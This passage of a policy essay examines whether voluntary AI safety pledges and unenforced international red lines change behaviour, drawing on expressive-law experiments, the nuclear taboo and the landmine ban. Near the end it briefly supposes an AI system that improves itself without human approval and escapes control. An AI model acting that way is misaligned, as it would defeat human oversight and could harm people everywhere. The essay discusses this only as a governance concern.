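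The answers also varied in quality. Google listed specific measures, such as contributing €25 million to a fund for fact-checkers. The social media platform X assured Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't explain what they were doing. Stability.ai cited its membership of an industry initiative as evidence of cooperation, without describing anything it had contributed.

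The Brennan Center, which had itself praised the signers in 2024, concluded that many companies had been able to take credit for signing without accounting for what they did afterward. But the findings don't establish that the silent companies broke their promises. The researchers took every company's account at face value because the accord gave outsiders no right to audit and set no common measures of progress. A company would therefore have scored well if it exaggerated its work, or badly if it did a great deal but reported nothing.

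The findings also don't show that the public was worse off than it would have been with no accord. The eight commitments gave Warner and the Brennan Center a checklist that made it easier to notice what was missing. Far more companies answered Warner than answered the Brennan Center, and they may have taken his questions more seriously because the Senate can pass laws.

### Whether pledges weaken the pressure for law

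An unearned reputation matters more if it keeps legislators from acting. The political scientists Neil Malhotra and Michael Tomz and the psychologist Benoît Monin tested this idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), using experiments on three groups that tend to demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. When participants learned that companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary programs, all three groups became less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Critics of the White House accord should find that worrying, since most of the leading American developers signed it together. But opinions about pollution in an experiment may not predict how Congress would vote on AI.

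The events of September 29 seem at first to demonstrate this harm. Earlier that day, Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill, and a Republican blocked it. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

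But the accord can't have blocked Warner's bill or stalled the wider Senate talks, because both setbacks came before the White House released it. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). According to Roll Call, Cruz said that the bill would put too much power in the hands of the board and the Commerce Department, that federal standards also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that he was working on his own bill with senators from both parties. That morning, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had already reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

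A weaker version of the charge holds. After the White House meeting, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, resisted calls to regulate AI and made no commitment to legislate. He instead praised the industry's statement of principles and its layers of review to reporters. Johnson was using a voluntary text to answer a question about law, which is what critics mean by cover. He might well have opposed legislation without the statement, but he would have needed a different answer.

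### Signers who fought binding rules

California provides better evidence about the companies themselves, because several fought a state bill shortly after making voluntary promises on the same subject. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow written safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply. Legislators passed it in August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

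OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed at Seoul, and all three opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor that the federal government should set such rules, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Meta objected mainly that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with openly released models, which would discourage open release.

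Other Seoul signers took different positions. Anthropic asked legislators to remove penalties that could apply before any harm occurred and to drop a proposed regulatory agency. After legislators accepted many of its requests, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose company xAI had also signed at Seoul, said California should probably pass it.

The split continued in 2025 over SB 53, a narrower California bill on transparency. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Critics could see this as an open request to let a voluntary agreement substitute for a law, although the EU code is a way to meet binding duties.

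Brockman, who signed the White House accord for OpenAI, personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's frontier AI bill. The group argues that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. A company's signature on a voluntary pledge is evidently a very poor guide to whether it will support a binding version.

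### Vague words and quiet reinterpretation

A party can also weaken a commitment without breaking it or lobbying against anything, by keeping the words and quietly reinterpreting them to forbid less. Outsiders find this hard to object to because the text hasn't changed and nobody has the authority to rule on its meaning. Some states appear to have done this with their own AI declarations.

The White House accord leaves plenty of room for reinterpretation. The companies promised that their models would not access systems "in unintended ways," but did not settle whose intentions count. If a developer tells a model to probe a network without the network owner's knowledge, the developer intended the access but the owner did not. Paraphrases of the accord also differ in strength. webindia123 says the companies agreed that they "must" adopt the four layers, while Mascellino uses "should."

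The most important word in the promise is "independent," but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signers never defined who qualifies as an independent auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that left out the most serious risks, and customers might mistake the favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but anyone can confirm that these details are missing by reading what the companies signed.

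The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in 2025, drew similar criticism. A critic on an AI safety forum complained that it did not name a single line. The critic argued that this made it a request for good AI governance, which almost anyone could sign. Its definition of a red line would also cover bad prohibitions, such as a ban on any AI system that threatens many jobs or ever communicates something inaccurate. The critic predicted trouble when signatories discovered that they had supported very different things.

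One of the organizers replied that the vagueness was deliberate. Even the core team was unsure of the exact wording and thought some versions would do more harm than good. Insisting on a particular red line would probably have made the project fail, so they left the choice to negotiators. The organizer added that a threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still be useful. For example, regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants can set a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, and the precise figure matters less than having one.

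This is a reasonable defense of a petition, which is meant to start negotiations, but it would be a poor defense of the resulting agreement. If governments also left the lines undefined to win more signatures, each could claim to be complying from the first day. The critic's worry about signatories applies more strongly to governments, because they have lawyers who can find the most convenient interpretation.

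### Telling a sincere objection from safety-washing

Companies accused of hypocrisy can fairly reply that someone can support a principle and still think a particular bill is a bad way to apply it. A developer might sincerely want limits on dangerous models and also believe that fifty states shouldn't each write their own, or that a bill's liability rules would end open release. If every objection counted as proof of bad faith, no company could criticize a badly drafted law. But an insincere company would give the same reasons. Those reasons are cheap talk too, so observers have to look at what the company does.

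It is some evidence of good faith when a company proposes amendments to a bill and drops its opposition once it gets them, as Anthropic roughly did with SB 1047. A company that got what it asked for and then raised new objections would look much worse. Observers should also check what the amendments would change, because even an offer made in good faith can remove a bill's means of enforcement. Anthropic's requests weakened the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and that power may be the most important part of a limit on AI behavior.

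Spending is harder to fake, because a company that funds a campaign to repeal a safety law, or to defeat the legislators who wrote it, is giving up money to avoid being bound. What the company wants in the law's place also matters. OpenAI's stated reasons in 2024 are consistent with paying to replace state laws with a federal standard of similar strength, but not with paying to remove them without a replacement. However, executives can donate as individuals, and trade associations can lobby for members who stay silent. A fair test would include the associations a company funds and a public request for the company to say whether it agrees with them.

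The third kind of conduct is accepting an outside audit that the company doesn't control. Desai suggests checking whether the auditor disclosed its commercial ties, what it left out of scope, and whether it was free to report bad news. Khanna's proposal that auditors report to a federal agency would make the test stricter. A company with legitimate secrets might refuse to publish a full report, but it could still show one to a regulator.

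The six companies that signed at the White House wrote that it might make sense to turn their four steps into law, which makes an unusually clear test of their commitment possible. Warner's bill went well beyond those steps, so a signer could oppose it without contradicting itself. If Congress took up a bill containing only the four steps and a penalty for skipping them, the penalty would be the only new thing for the companies to object to.

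## The case that a prohibition without penalties can still change behavior

When American airports banned smoking, most smokers complied as soon as they knew about the ban, and rude remarks from other travelers helped deter the rest. Dog owners responded similarly to laws that made them clean up after their dogs. Cooter (1998), in *Expressive Law and Economics*, suggests that both laws worked without much help from the police. Legal scholars call this an expressive effect, a change in behavior that comes from a rule's message, apart from any penalty. If AI red lines can have this effect, a declaration could matter even when its signers can break it without punishment.

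Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, distinguished what laws express from how they directly control behavior. He was mainly interested in how legislators could design legal statements to change social norms, but he also argued that they shouldn't enact a statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems. Supporters of an AI declaration therefore can't answer the charge of safety-washing just by saying that the text expresses the right values.

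In 2000, the legal scholar Matthew Adler published a skeptical survey of expressive theories of law, but he criticized only theories that rest on a law's linguistic meaning. In a later reply to two critics, he stressed that he had not meant to challenge other theories, such as those about a law's cultural impact. His skepticism is a good reason not to treat a red line as an achievement merely because of what it means, but it leaves open whether publishing one changes what people do.

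To test that claim, suppose governments agree that no AI system may lead people to believe it is human, but provide no inspectors or fines. A company sells insurance by phone using software that sounds exactly like a person, and it suspects customers would hang up if they knew. Under the expressive theories, the company might still tell them the truth for several reasons.

### Coordination around a focal point

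The economist Thomas Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two hadn't agreed on a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. Grand Central at noon is a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough that each person expects the others to choose it too.

In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), McAdams argues that laws often work by creating focal points. One of his examples, from the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, is a one-way street sign. Drivers would probably follow it even without a fine, because they want to avoid a head-on collision.

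Drivers on a one-way street don't have conflicting interests, but Schelling thought an outsider's suggestion could also help people who do. If a traffic light breaks and a bystander starts directing cars, each driver would still like to go first. But a driver who sees the bystander wave the other car through expects it to move, and would rather stop than crash.

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tried this out with a game known as hawk-dove or chicken. Two players each decide whether to insist on getting their way or to give way. The payoffs, in dollars, were as follows, with A's listed first:

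| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **A insists** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

The researchers recruited 103 undergraduates. Eight served as "leaders," and the others played about nine rounds each, always against a new and anonymous opponent. Some groups received no advice. In others, the experimenter spun a spinner in full view before each round to recommend one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other gives way. In the remaining groups, a leader wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. Some leaders had won a lottery, and others had the best scores on a quiz about a recent election. The experimenter told everyone who received advice that they were free to ignore it.

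Without advice, 51% of players' choices matched the recommendation they would have received, about what chance would predict. Players followed the spinner 65% of the time, the lottery winners 74% and the quiz winners 76%. The quiz winners had significantly more influence than the spinner, but the gap between the lottery winners and the quiz winners could easily have been chance. The spinner alone, which had no authority or opinion, produced more than half of the total effect.

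It is surprising that people would give way to a spinner. If both players choose at random, each earns 50 cents on average. If both always follow the spinner, they never clash, and each earns a dollar on average. But once the spinner has stopped, the player who is supposed to give way can expect nothing. McAdams and Nadler found no sign that the advice had less influence on these players than on those it favored. The students even came to judge fairness by the spinner's result, considering an opponent's insistence fair only if the recommendation had allowed it.

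The effect depends on both players fearing a clash. If a clash paid each player 50 cents instead of costing a dollar, insisting would pay better whatever the other player did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and a player who followed a recommendation to give way would simply lose money. McAdams and Nadler acknowledge this limit, and their follow-up study, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, repeats that the parties need some common incentive to coordinate. Focal points can therefore help red lines only if the skeptics' main example, the prisoner's dilemma, misdescribes the situation.

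Part of the impersonation ban would be easy to coordinate. Companies that are willing to disclose need a signal that the public will recognize, perhaps a standard sentence at the start of each call. Most would have little reason to prefer one sentence over another, so they would probably adopt whichever one an international text recommended. Getting companies to disclose at all is harder. If an undisclosed AI voice sells more insurance no matter what competitors do, coordination gives a company no reason to disclose.

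The line also has to be clear. The spinner pointed at one of two outcomes, and nobody could argue about which. A ban on "impersonation," however, might cover using a human first name and an artificial cough, or only lying in answer to a direct question. If each company expects the others to choose the reading that suits them, the ban doesn't give them a focal point.

### Tipping points and internalized norms

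Cooter also starts from people's expectations of one another, but he looks at whole communities. In his terms, a social norm exists when almost everyone agrees on how they ought to behave and the agreement affects what they do. Upholding a norm often gets harder as fewer people do it. For example, asking a smoker to stop is riskier in a building full of smokers. A community can therefore get stuck with nearly everyone breaking a rule that most of them would like everyone to keep.

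In one of his illustrations, everyone starts out doing wrong, and people are better off doing right only once more than 30% of them do it. Suppose legislators pass a law with no enforcement, and 31% of people obey out of respect for the law. People are now slightly better off doing right, so others join in until 75% comply. The state would need coercion to make the remaining 25% comply. But if only 25% of people obey at first, they are still worse off than if they did wrong, so they gradually stop obeying. The percentages are invented, but the example shows how similar laws could have very different results.

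In telephone sales, a ban on hiding that a caller is a machine could plausibly sustain itself if enough large companies followed it at the start. While few companies disclose that their callers are machines, the ones that do would lose business. Once most disclose, customers may grow suspicious of any voice that doesn't identify itself, and companies that hide their machines would then lose more business than those that disclose. If only a handful of companies followed the ban at first, they would probably drop it within a year or two.

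Nobody knows where that tipping point is, and Cooter thinks lawmakers seldom have such information about any norm. He therefore advises caution about laws that are supposed to enforce themselves, since failed attempts can breed cynicism. He also thinks these laws succeed only when they draw on people's existing sense of justice. A ban on impersonation might meet that condition, because most people already dislike being tricked. A limit on how much computing power a developer may use for training has much less basis in everyday morality.

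Cooter's other argument concerns people's values. In his account, people have internalized a norm if they will keep to it even when they lose by doing so on balance. A few people will give up a lot to uphold a norm, many will give up a little, and some won't give up anything. He argues that internalizing a norm can be rational because employers and business partners reward good character. If an honest reputation brings someone better jobs, that person may gain by becoming honest, by both their old values and their new ones.

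This part of the theory gives unenforced red lines only limited support, because Cooter's main example of a law that improves people's character is contract law, which courts enforce. In his example, a dishonest person has no reason to change while contracts are unenforceable, because they gain more by cheating than they lose through other people's disapproval. The prospect of legal penalties makes honesty the better choice. Existing scruples can support a rule without penalties, but in this example people have a reason to acquire those scruples only if there are penalties.

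### Information about danger and disapproval

McAdams's second mechanism, which doesn't depend on coordination, is that people can learn about a risk or about public opinion from a new law. When legislators restrict smoking, they reveal that they take the health risks seriously and that the public generally disapproves of smoking. Some smokers revise their beliefs and smoke less, whether or not anyone fines them.

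A sales manager might believe that customers don't care whether they are talking to a machine. If dozens of governments declare it unacceptable not to tell them, the manager has reason to reconsider. The company might start disclosing because it now expects customers to be angry if it doesn't, even though the ban itself carries no penalty.

A declaration is informative only if its signers would have refused to sign a text they disagreed with, so a government that signs every AI declaration reveals almost nothing by signing another. Vague wording also makes a declaration less informative, because companies can't tell which practices people object to. If several large countries publicly refuse to sign, companies may conclude that disapproval is less widespread than they had thought.

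A statement's legal force matters little to its value as evidence. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had no authority over anyone, but they understood AI systems better than most diplomats do. Their statement is probably better evidence that self-improving AI is dangerous than a ministerial communiqué with the same wording, though it is worse evidence of what voters will tolerate.

### Experiments on rules too weak to deter

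Hawk-dove players have a selfish reason to follow a recommendation. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, ran a harder test, in which obeying one of the rules cost students money. They put 102 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland into anonymous groups of three and gave each student 20 points, worth about 45 cents apiece. Students could keep their points or put any number of them in a common fund, which paid every member half a point for each point in it. If all three contributed everything, each earned 30 points. But any one of them could earn 10 points more by keeping all 20, whatever the other two did.

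The rule required students to contribute all 20 points or lose a fixed number. A deduction of 14 points was enough to make free-riding unprofitable, but a deduction of 4 was not. The experimenters imposed the rules on 42 of the students and let the other 60 vote on them. The students contributed the following shares of their points on average:

| | No deduction | 4-point deduction | 14-point deduction |
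|---|---|---|---|
| **Experimenters decided** | 30% | 38% | 93% |
| **Group voted for the rule** | – | 64% | 96% |
| **Group voted against the rule** | 22% (after rejecting 4 points), 15% (after rejecting 14) | – | – |

The weak penalty had no statistically significant effect when the experimenters imposed it. But members of groups that had voted for the same penalty contributed 64%, about three times as much as members of groups that had voted it down.

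Students evidently contributed more because the rule passed, whichever way they had voted. Generous students might have been more likely to vote for the rule, so Tyran and Feld compared students who had voted the same way. Those who voted yes contributed 62% if the rule passed and 17% if it failed, while those who voted no contributed 68% and 23%. Many people will cooperate if they expect others to, and the students' predictions suggest that the vote changed what they expected. They expected the other two members to contribute about 25% of their points if neither had voted for the rule, and about 95% if both had.

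A rule therefore looks more promising when those bound by it choose it than when outsiders impose it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments chose them, at least formally. UNESCO's member states chose to reject mass surveillance, but the firms that sell surveillance software had no vote. The impersonation ban would have the same weakness if governments wrote it alone, because the telephone sales company would be like the students who had the weak rule imposed on them.

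However, the 4-point penalty, though small, applied to every student who broke the rule. McAdams and Nadler point out that a student who planned to keep the points was better off without the deduction, so a yes vote was a sign that the voter meant to contribute. Signing a red line with no penalty is not such a sign, because a signer who plans to cross the line loses nothing by signing. The experiment is therefore good evidence for small penalties that the parties choose themselves, but weaker evidence for having no penalties at all.

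An earlier experiment by Iris Bohnet and Cooter, which McAdams and Nadler describe, came closer to isolating the effect of the wording. In their game, everyone did best if all the players made the same cooperative choice, but many groups failed to do so. The researchers then told players that anyone who made the other choice had a 10% chance of being "punished" by a loss of 200 cents, and also raised the payoff for that choice by 20 cents. The two changes cancel out on average, yet significantly more players cooperated. McAdams and Nadler suggest that players may instead have disliked the risk of a large loss or wanted to please the researchers.

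Galbiati and Vertova (2008), in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, varied the required minimum contribution while keeping financial incentives the same. The stated minimum significantly affected average contributions. In a related experiment, Galbiati and Vertova (2007) found that such obligations work partly by changing beliefs about what others will do. But the obligations could not sustain cooperation over time and affected only how quickly it declined. An unexpected increase in the minimum temporarily revived contributions, while a reduction did not change the decline.

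That pattern suggests that a single declaration on AI may not have a lasting effect, however well worded. Governments might need to restate and tighten their red lines regularly to keep them influential, and even then each revival might be short. The experiments by McAdams and Nadler and by Tyran and Feld are less informative about how long an effect lasts, because players met each opponent only once in the first and played only once in the second.

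Weak rules could also displace informal pressure, much as critics fear that pledges displace legislation. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) found some displacement in another experiment, where mild legal penalties partly replaced the punishment that people would otherwise have imposed on one another. Overall, compliance still rose and enforcement cost less. A red line with no penalty might displace outside pressure without adding even a mild sanction.

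Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarcer, because few governments pass laws with token penalties and then repeal them. Some Swiss cantons used to fine people a symbolic sum for not voting, and the economist Patricia Funk found in a 2007 study that turnout fell after they abolished the fine. The fine was so small that the money can hardly explain the drop. But repealing a duty may signal that it no longer matters, so we can't tell from the drop how much turnout would have risen if a canton had introduced the duty for the first time. For AI, this suggests that governments should hesitate to withdraw a red line, even one that seems to have accomplished little.

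Tyran and Feld cite another field study, of 48 irrigation systems in southern India. Where farmers said that most of them had helped to write the rules, they had a higher opinion of the rules, and the systems were better maintained. Farmers who already got along well may have been more likely to write rules together, so the study is weaker evidence than the experiment. Tyran and Feld conclude that lawmaking can activate norms a community already has, but doubt that it can easily create new ones.

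### From students to states and companies

The students who obeyed the weak rule gave up very little. Contributing everything left them 6 points, or about $2.70, worse off than keeping everything and paying the fine. An AI company might lose billions by staying behind a red line. Cooter's account of internalized norms suggests that this difference matters a great deal, because fewer people uphold a norm when doing so requires a larger sacrifice. The theory of focal points also suggests that the stakes matter, because a game of hawk-dove can turn into a prisoner's dilemma if the prize grows while the harm from a clash stays the same.

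Governments may care about their standing, even though states and companies lack a conscience. In *A Theory of Expressive International Law*, Geisinger and Stein (2007) argue that treaties change states' behavior because states want to belong to the global community and have its esteem. They trace the idea to Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist. On this view, a government that had signed the impersonation ban would hesitate to run fake human accounts in foreign elections, because being caught would embarrass it in front of other signers.

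The argument holds only if the government values the opinion of an audience that is likely to learn of a violation. A government that secretly runs fake accounts may expect never to be caught, or may care more about the opinion of its allies, some of whom do the same. Geisinger and Stein consider esteem especially important for human rights treaties because states rarely use coercion to enforce them, but they acknowledge recent evidence that those treaties have been ineffective.

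A better defense of unenforced red lines is that individuals can respond to a prohibition even if an organization would rather ignore it. Software that denies being a machine needs an engineer to write it, an official to approve its purchase, and investors to fund it.

An engineer who thinks impersonation is wrong could refuse to work on it more easily by citing a rule the company had signed than by appealing to personal scruples. A purchasing official might use the declaration to turn down a supplier without winning an argument about ethics. Even for an investor with no moral objection, a business built on disguised callers is a riskier investment if the ban suggests that governments may later impose fines or that customers will react badly. This reason for caution weakens each year that governments do nothing.

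People in the same organization will react differently to a red line. Nadler (2017) argues that people's responses to the law depend on their commitments to the groups they belong to. A red line may influence engineers if colleagues they respect treat it as a professional standard, but have very little effect if they see it as the work of outsiders who don't understand the technology. It probably helps that OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in their own names.

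Employees also need enough power for their objections to affect what the company does. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings in 2026, and a company can reassign an unwelcome task to someone who doesn't mind doing it. Even engineers with sincere objections may comply if refusing means losing a job and a large amount of stock. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, questions whether penalties are the typical reason people obey the law, but obeying most laws doesn't require giving up that much.

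These difficulties are smaller for some red lines than for others. A company that makes millions of disguised sales calls needs many employees who know about them, and any customer might become suspicious and complain. A developer that lets an AI system improve itself inside its own data center may need only a small team, and no customer would notice.

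## The case that declarations grow into norms

A declaration that changes very little in its first year may still matter twenty years later. Political scientists who study international norms, the shared standards of how states ought to behave, point out that governments once defended slavery and denied women the vote, and that hardly anyone now debates either question. On this view, it is too early to judge AI red lines by whether governments and companies obey them today, and the better test is whether people are coming to take them for granted.

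Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, gave the best-known account of how that happens. They divide the life of a norm into three stages:

| Stage | Who acts | Why they act | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Campaigners ("norm entrepreneurs"), working through NGOs or international bodies | Empathy, altruism, belief in the cause | They persuade a first group of governments |
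| Cascade | Those governments, along with international organizations and campaign networks | Other governments want to look legitimate, fit in and be well thought of | Praise, criticism and sometimes material pressure |
| Internalization | Professions and civil services | Training and habit | People stop asking whether to comply |

Women's suffrage went through all three stages. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for the number of countries with women's suffrage to reach twenty. Until then, every country that adopted it did so under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. About 48 more countries adopted it in the next twenty years, including some whose governments faced no domestic pressure and were copying other countries.

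This second stage is a norm cascade, in which many states adopt a norm quickly because others have. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Which states accept the norm also matters. A state is critical if the norm would fail in its purpose without that state, and a few others carry weight because of their moral standing, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela.

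The one-third figure describes past cases and is not a law. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or can predict when one will, and that many never do. For example, some of the people who campaigned for suffrage and against slavery also ran a powerful international campaign against alcohol, which failed.

### The taboo on using nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Tannenwald (2007), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that fear of retaliation, the usual explanation, can't fully account for this, because nuclear powers have also held back against enemies who couldn't retaliate in kind. The United States had a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage for about a decade after 1945. It later fought in Vietnam and Iraq without using nuclear weapons, Britain did the same in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted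 defeat in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, a small nuclear weapon would have been useful against Iraqi troops in the desert and would have killed few civilians.

Tannenwald also points to the behavior of countries without nuclear weapons. Argentina attacked British territory in 1982, and Iraq attacked both American forces and Israel in 1991. They may have been counting on their opponents' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

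This reluctance took time to develop. During the Korean War and the 1954 crisis over islands off the Chinese coast, some senior American officials talked openly about using nuclear weapons and drew up plans to do so. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officials rarely discussed the idea seriously. Tannenwald concludes that a taboo had developed and is a necessary part of the explanation, though she doesn't claim it explains most of the restraint.

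Other explanations are hard to rule out, and Tannenwald herself describes two. Realists would say that any tradition of non-use reflects the interests of the nuclear powers. Rationalists might accept that there is a taboo but see it as an obviously sensible convention, because the weapons are so destructive and impossible to defend against. The major powers may also have lost their appetite for war of any kind, though that wouldn't explain why they didn't use nuclear weapons in the many smaller wars they did fight.

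The taboo against using nuclear weapons suggests that a prohibition can last for decades with nobody to punish violations, which is encouraging for AI red lines. But the taboo didn't grow out of a promise by the nuclear powers never to use the weapons. They kept building them and planning for their use while the taboo was forming. The taboo is therefore much better evidence that norms can restrain governments than that declarations can produce norms.

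### What Americans say about breaking the taboo

The nuclear taboo is not absolute, since many people who dislike nuclear weapons would still support using them for a large military advantage. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on it. About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90% chance of success, and about 51% did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%.

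Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) describes Sagan and Valentino's next scenario, which they modeled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. In July 2015 they showed a representative sample of Americans an invented news story in which Iran had attacked a US warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender.

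Sagan and Valentino recall in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56% of respondents preferred the bomb to the invasion when the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians. When it would kill 2 million, almost half still preferred it and 59% said they would approve if the president used it, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. In another version that added a diplomatic settlement to the choices, about 40% still preferred the nuclear strike, and about as many chose the settlement.

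Another group read that the air strike would use conventional weapons but kill the same 100,000 people, and 67% preferred it to the invasion. This comparison is the most useful for judging the taboo because only the type of weapon changed. It suggests that describing the strike as nuclear lowered support by about 11 percentage points, which is a real effect but far too small to call the weapon unthinkable.

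*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger study that used the same scenario with 2,957 Americans and varied how many US troops would die if the ground war went on. These are the shares who preferred the nuclear strike, calculated from the study's supplementary tables:

| Projected US troop deaths | Strike kills 100,000 civilians | Strike kills 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 14% | 15% |
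| 100 | 21% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 25% |
| 8,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 36% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 36% |

Support at 20,000 deaths was lower than in 2015, but the later study recruited from an online panel and balanced it by party and sex, so the difference isn't evidence that the taboo has grown stronger. The trend within the table is more informative. Half of the respondents refused the smaller strike even with 40,000 American lives at stake, but many people who would refuse a strike at lower stakes would clearly approve one if enough American lives were at risk.

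Support also depended on which options people were given. Among those who had first considered only the strike that would kill 2 million, overall support for using nuclear weapons rose from 28% to 40% once the researchers added the smaller strike. Some described the smaller strike as a bargain. This may matter to negotiators of AI limits, since a dangerous system can look moderate beside a worse one.

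The surveys have limits as evidence against Tannenwald. Researchers who repeated the 2015 survey reported, in an article carried by Iran Daily, that support dropped dramatically when they changed the format of the question slightly, and especially when they prompted people to think about the ethics or legality of attacking civilians. Military lawyers would presumably raise both subjects before a real strike. The decision would also be made by a president, who has to consider how allies would react and whether other countries would feel free to follow the example, a worry that many opponents of the strike raised in the 2026 study. The surveys show that American public opinion would be a weak restraint on a president who wanted to break the taboo, but they don't measure how strongly presidents feel it.

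### The landmine ban

The ban on antipersonnel mines is a closer match for AI red lines, because campaigners set out to create a norm and wrote it down. Six NGOs launched the campaign in 1992. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the world's total, supported a ban. Britain and France, which both produced mines, came to support it in the middle of that year, and in December more than 120 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. The treaty is binding but barely enforced, because its parties report on themselves and it has no standing inspectorate or international penalties.

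The cascade happened even though the United States, Russia and China all stayed out. Petrova argues that great-power opposition can even help a new norm take off when NGOs and leading states promote it together.

The norm still seems to have influenced the United States. The US government had suspended exports of the mines in 1992, and American forces have hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. In the 1990s the government kept explaining why it needed an exception for South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take those explanations as evidence of a norm, since without one the government would have had nothing to explain. In 2014 Barack Obama's administration ruled out using the mines anywhere except the Korean Peninsula.

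But explanations are easy to give, and the restraint may have required little sacrifice. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American troops had little need to hold a fixed front line, where such mines are most useful. The policy was also easy to reverse. Donald Trump lifted Obama's limit in 2020, Joe Biden restored it in 2022, and two years later Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty. Nor did the norm restrain Russia, which has laid mines across Ukraine on an enormous scale since 2022.

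Then, in 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. All five were out by the end of February 2026. Under the treaty's terms, Ukraine couldn't complete a withdrawal during a war, so it announced that it was suspending its obligations instead.

These departures suggest that the norm had not been internalized, because governments don't reopen a question they take for granted. They resemble the survey results, with support for a prohibition falling as keeping it requires more sacrifice. But they also suggest that the treaty constrained some states that had a use for mines. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, giving up a weapon it later decided it needed, which is more than a selection effect would predict. About 160 states remain in the treaty, though most are far from Russia.

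### Where AI red lines stand

A third of the UN's 193 members would be 65 states. Twenty-one countries, about 11% of the members, backed September's appeal for control of frontier AI, and fewer backed the Paris Declaration. The Russian draft resolution passed the one-third mark in committee, but it concerns AI governance in general.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation is an exception. It has about three times the support that Finnemore and Sikkink's estimate requires, yet a norm against mass surveillance did not spread worldwide. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time, but its absence hardly explains this. In the suffrage count, a state was counted as accepting the norm when it let women vote. Endorsing a ban on two undefined practices requires much less of a state, so counting signatures on AI declarations will overstate how far a norm has spread.

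By most measures, AI red lines are still in the first stage. They have plenty of norm entrepreneurs, including the scientists who met in Beijing and the organizers of the Global Call. Some are trying to reach companies as well as governments. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, planned to write to AI companies urging them to reduce risks right away, according to Arete News. Going around governments has some precedent. Finnemore and Sikkink mention environmental activists who pressed McDonald's directly to give up its clamshell sandwich containers.

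The United States and China are the critical states for most AI red lines because they have the most capable developers. China's government has promoted its own plans for global AI governance since 2023, and Chinese scientists helped draft the Beijing red lines, but China did not join the Paris Declaration. The United States, which is wary of any global governance of AI, did not join either.

Landmine campaigners could succeed without the great powers because each country that gave up mines made its own fields safer. Limits on how governments use AI may work the same way. If 65 states stopped scoring their citizens' behavior, those citizens would benefit whatever China or the United States did. A ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human approval is different, because a system that escaped control in one country could harm people everywhere. The spread of such a ban among states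 with no advanced AI developers would achieve very little by itself, though it might add to the pressure on the states that have them.

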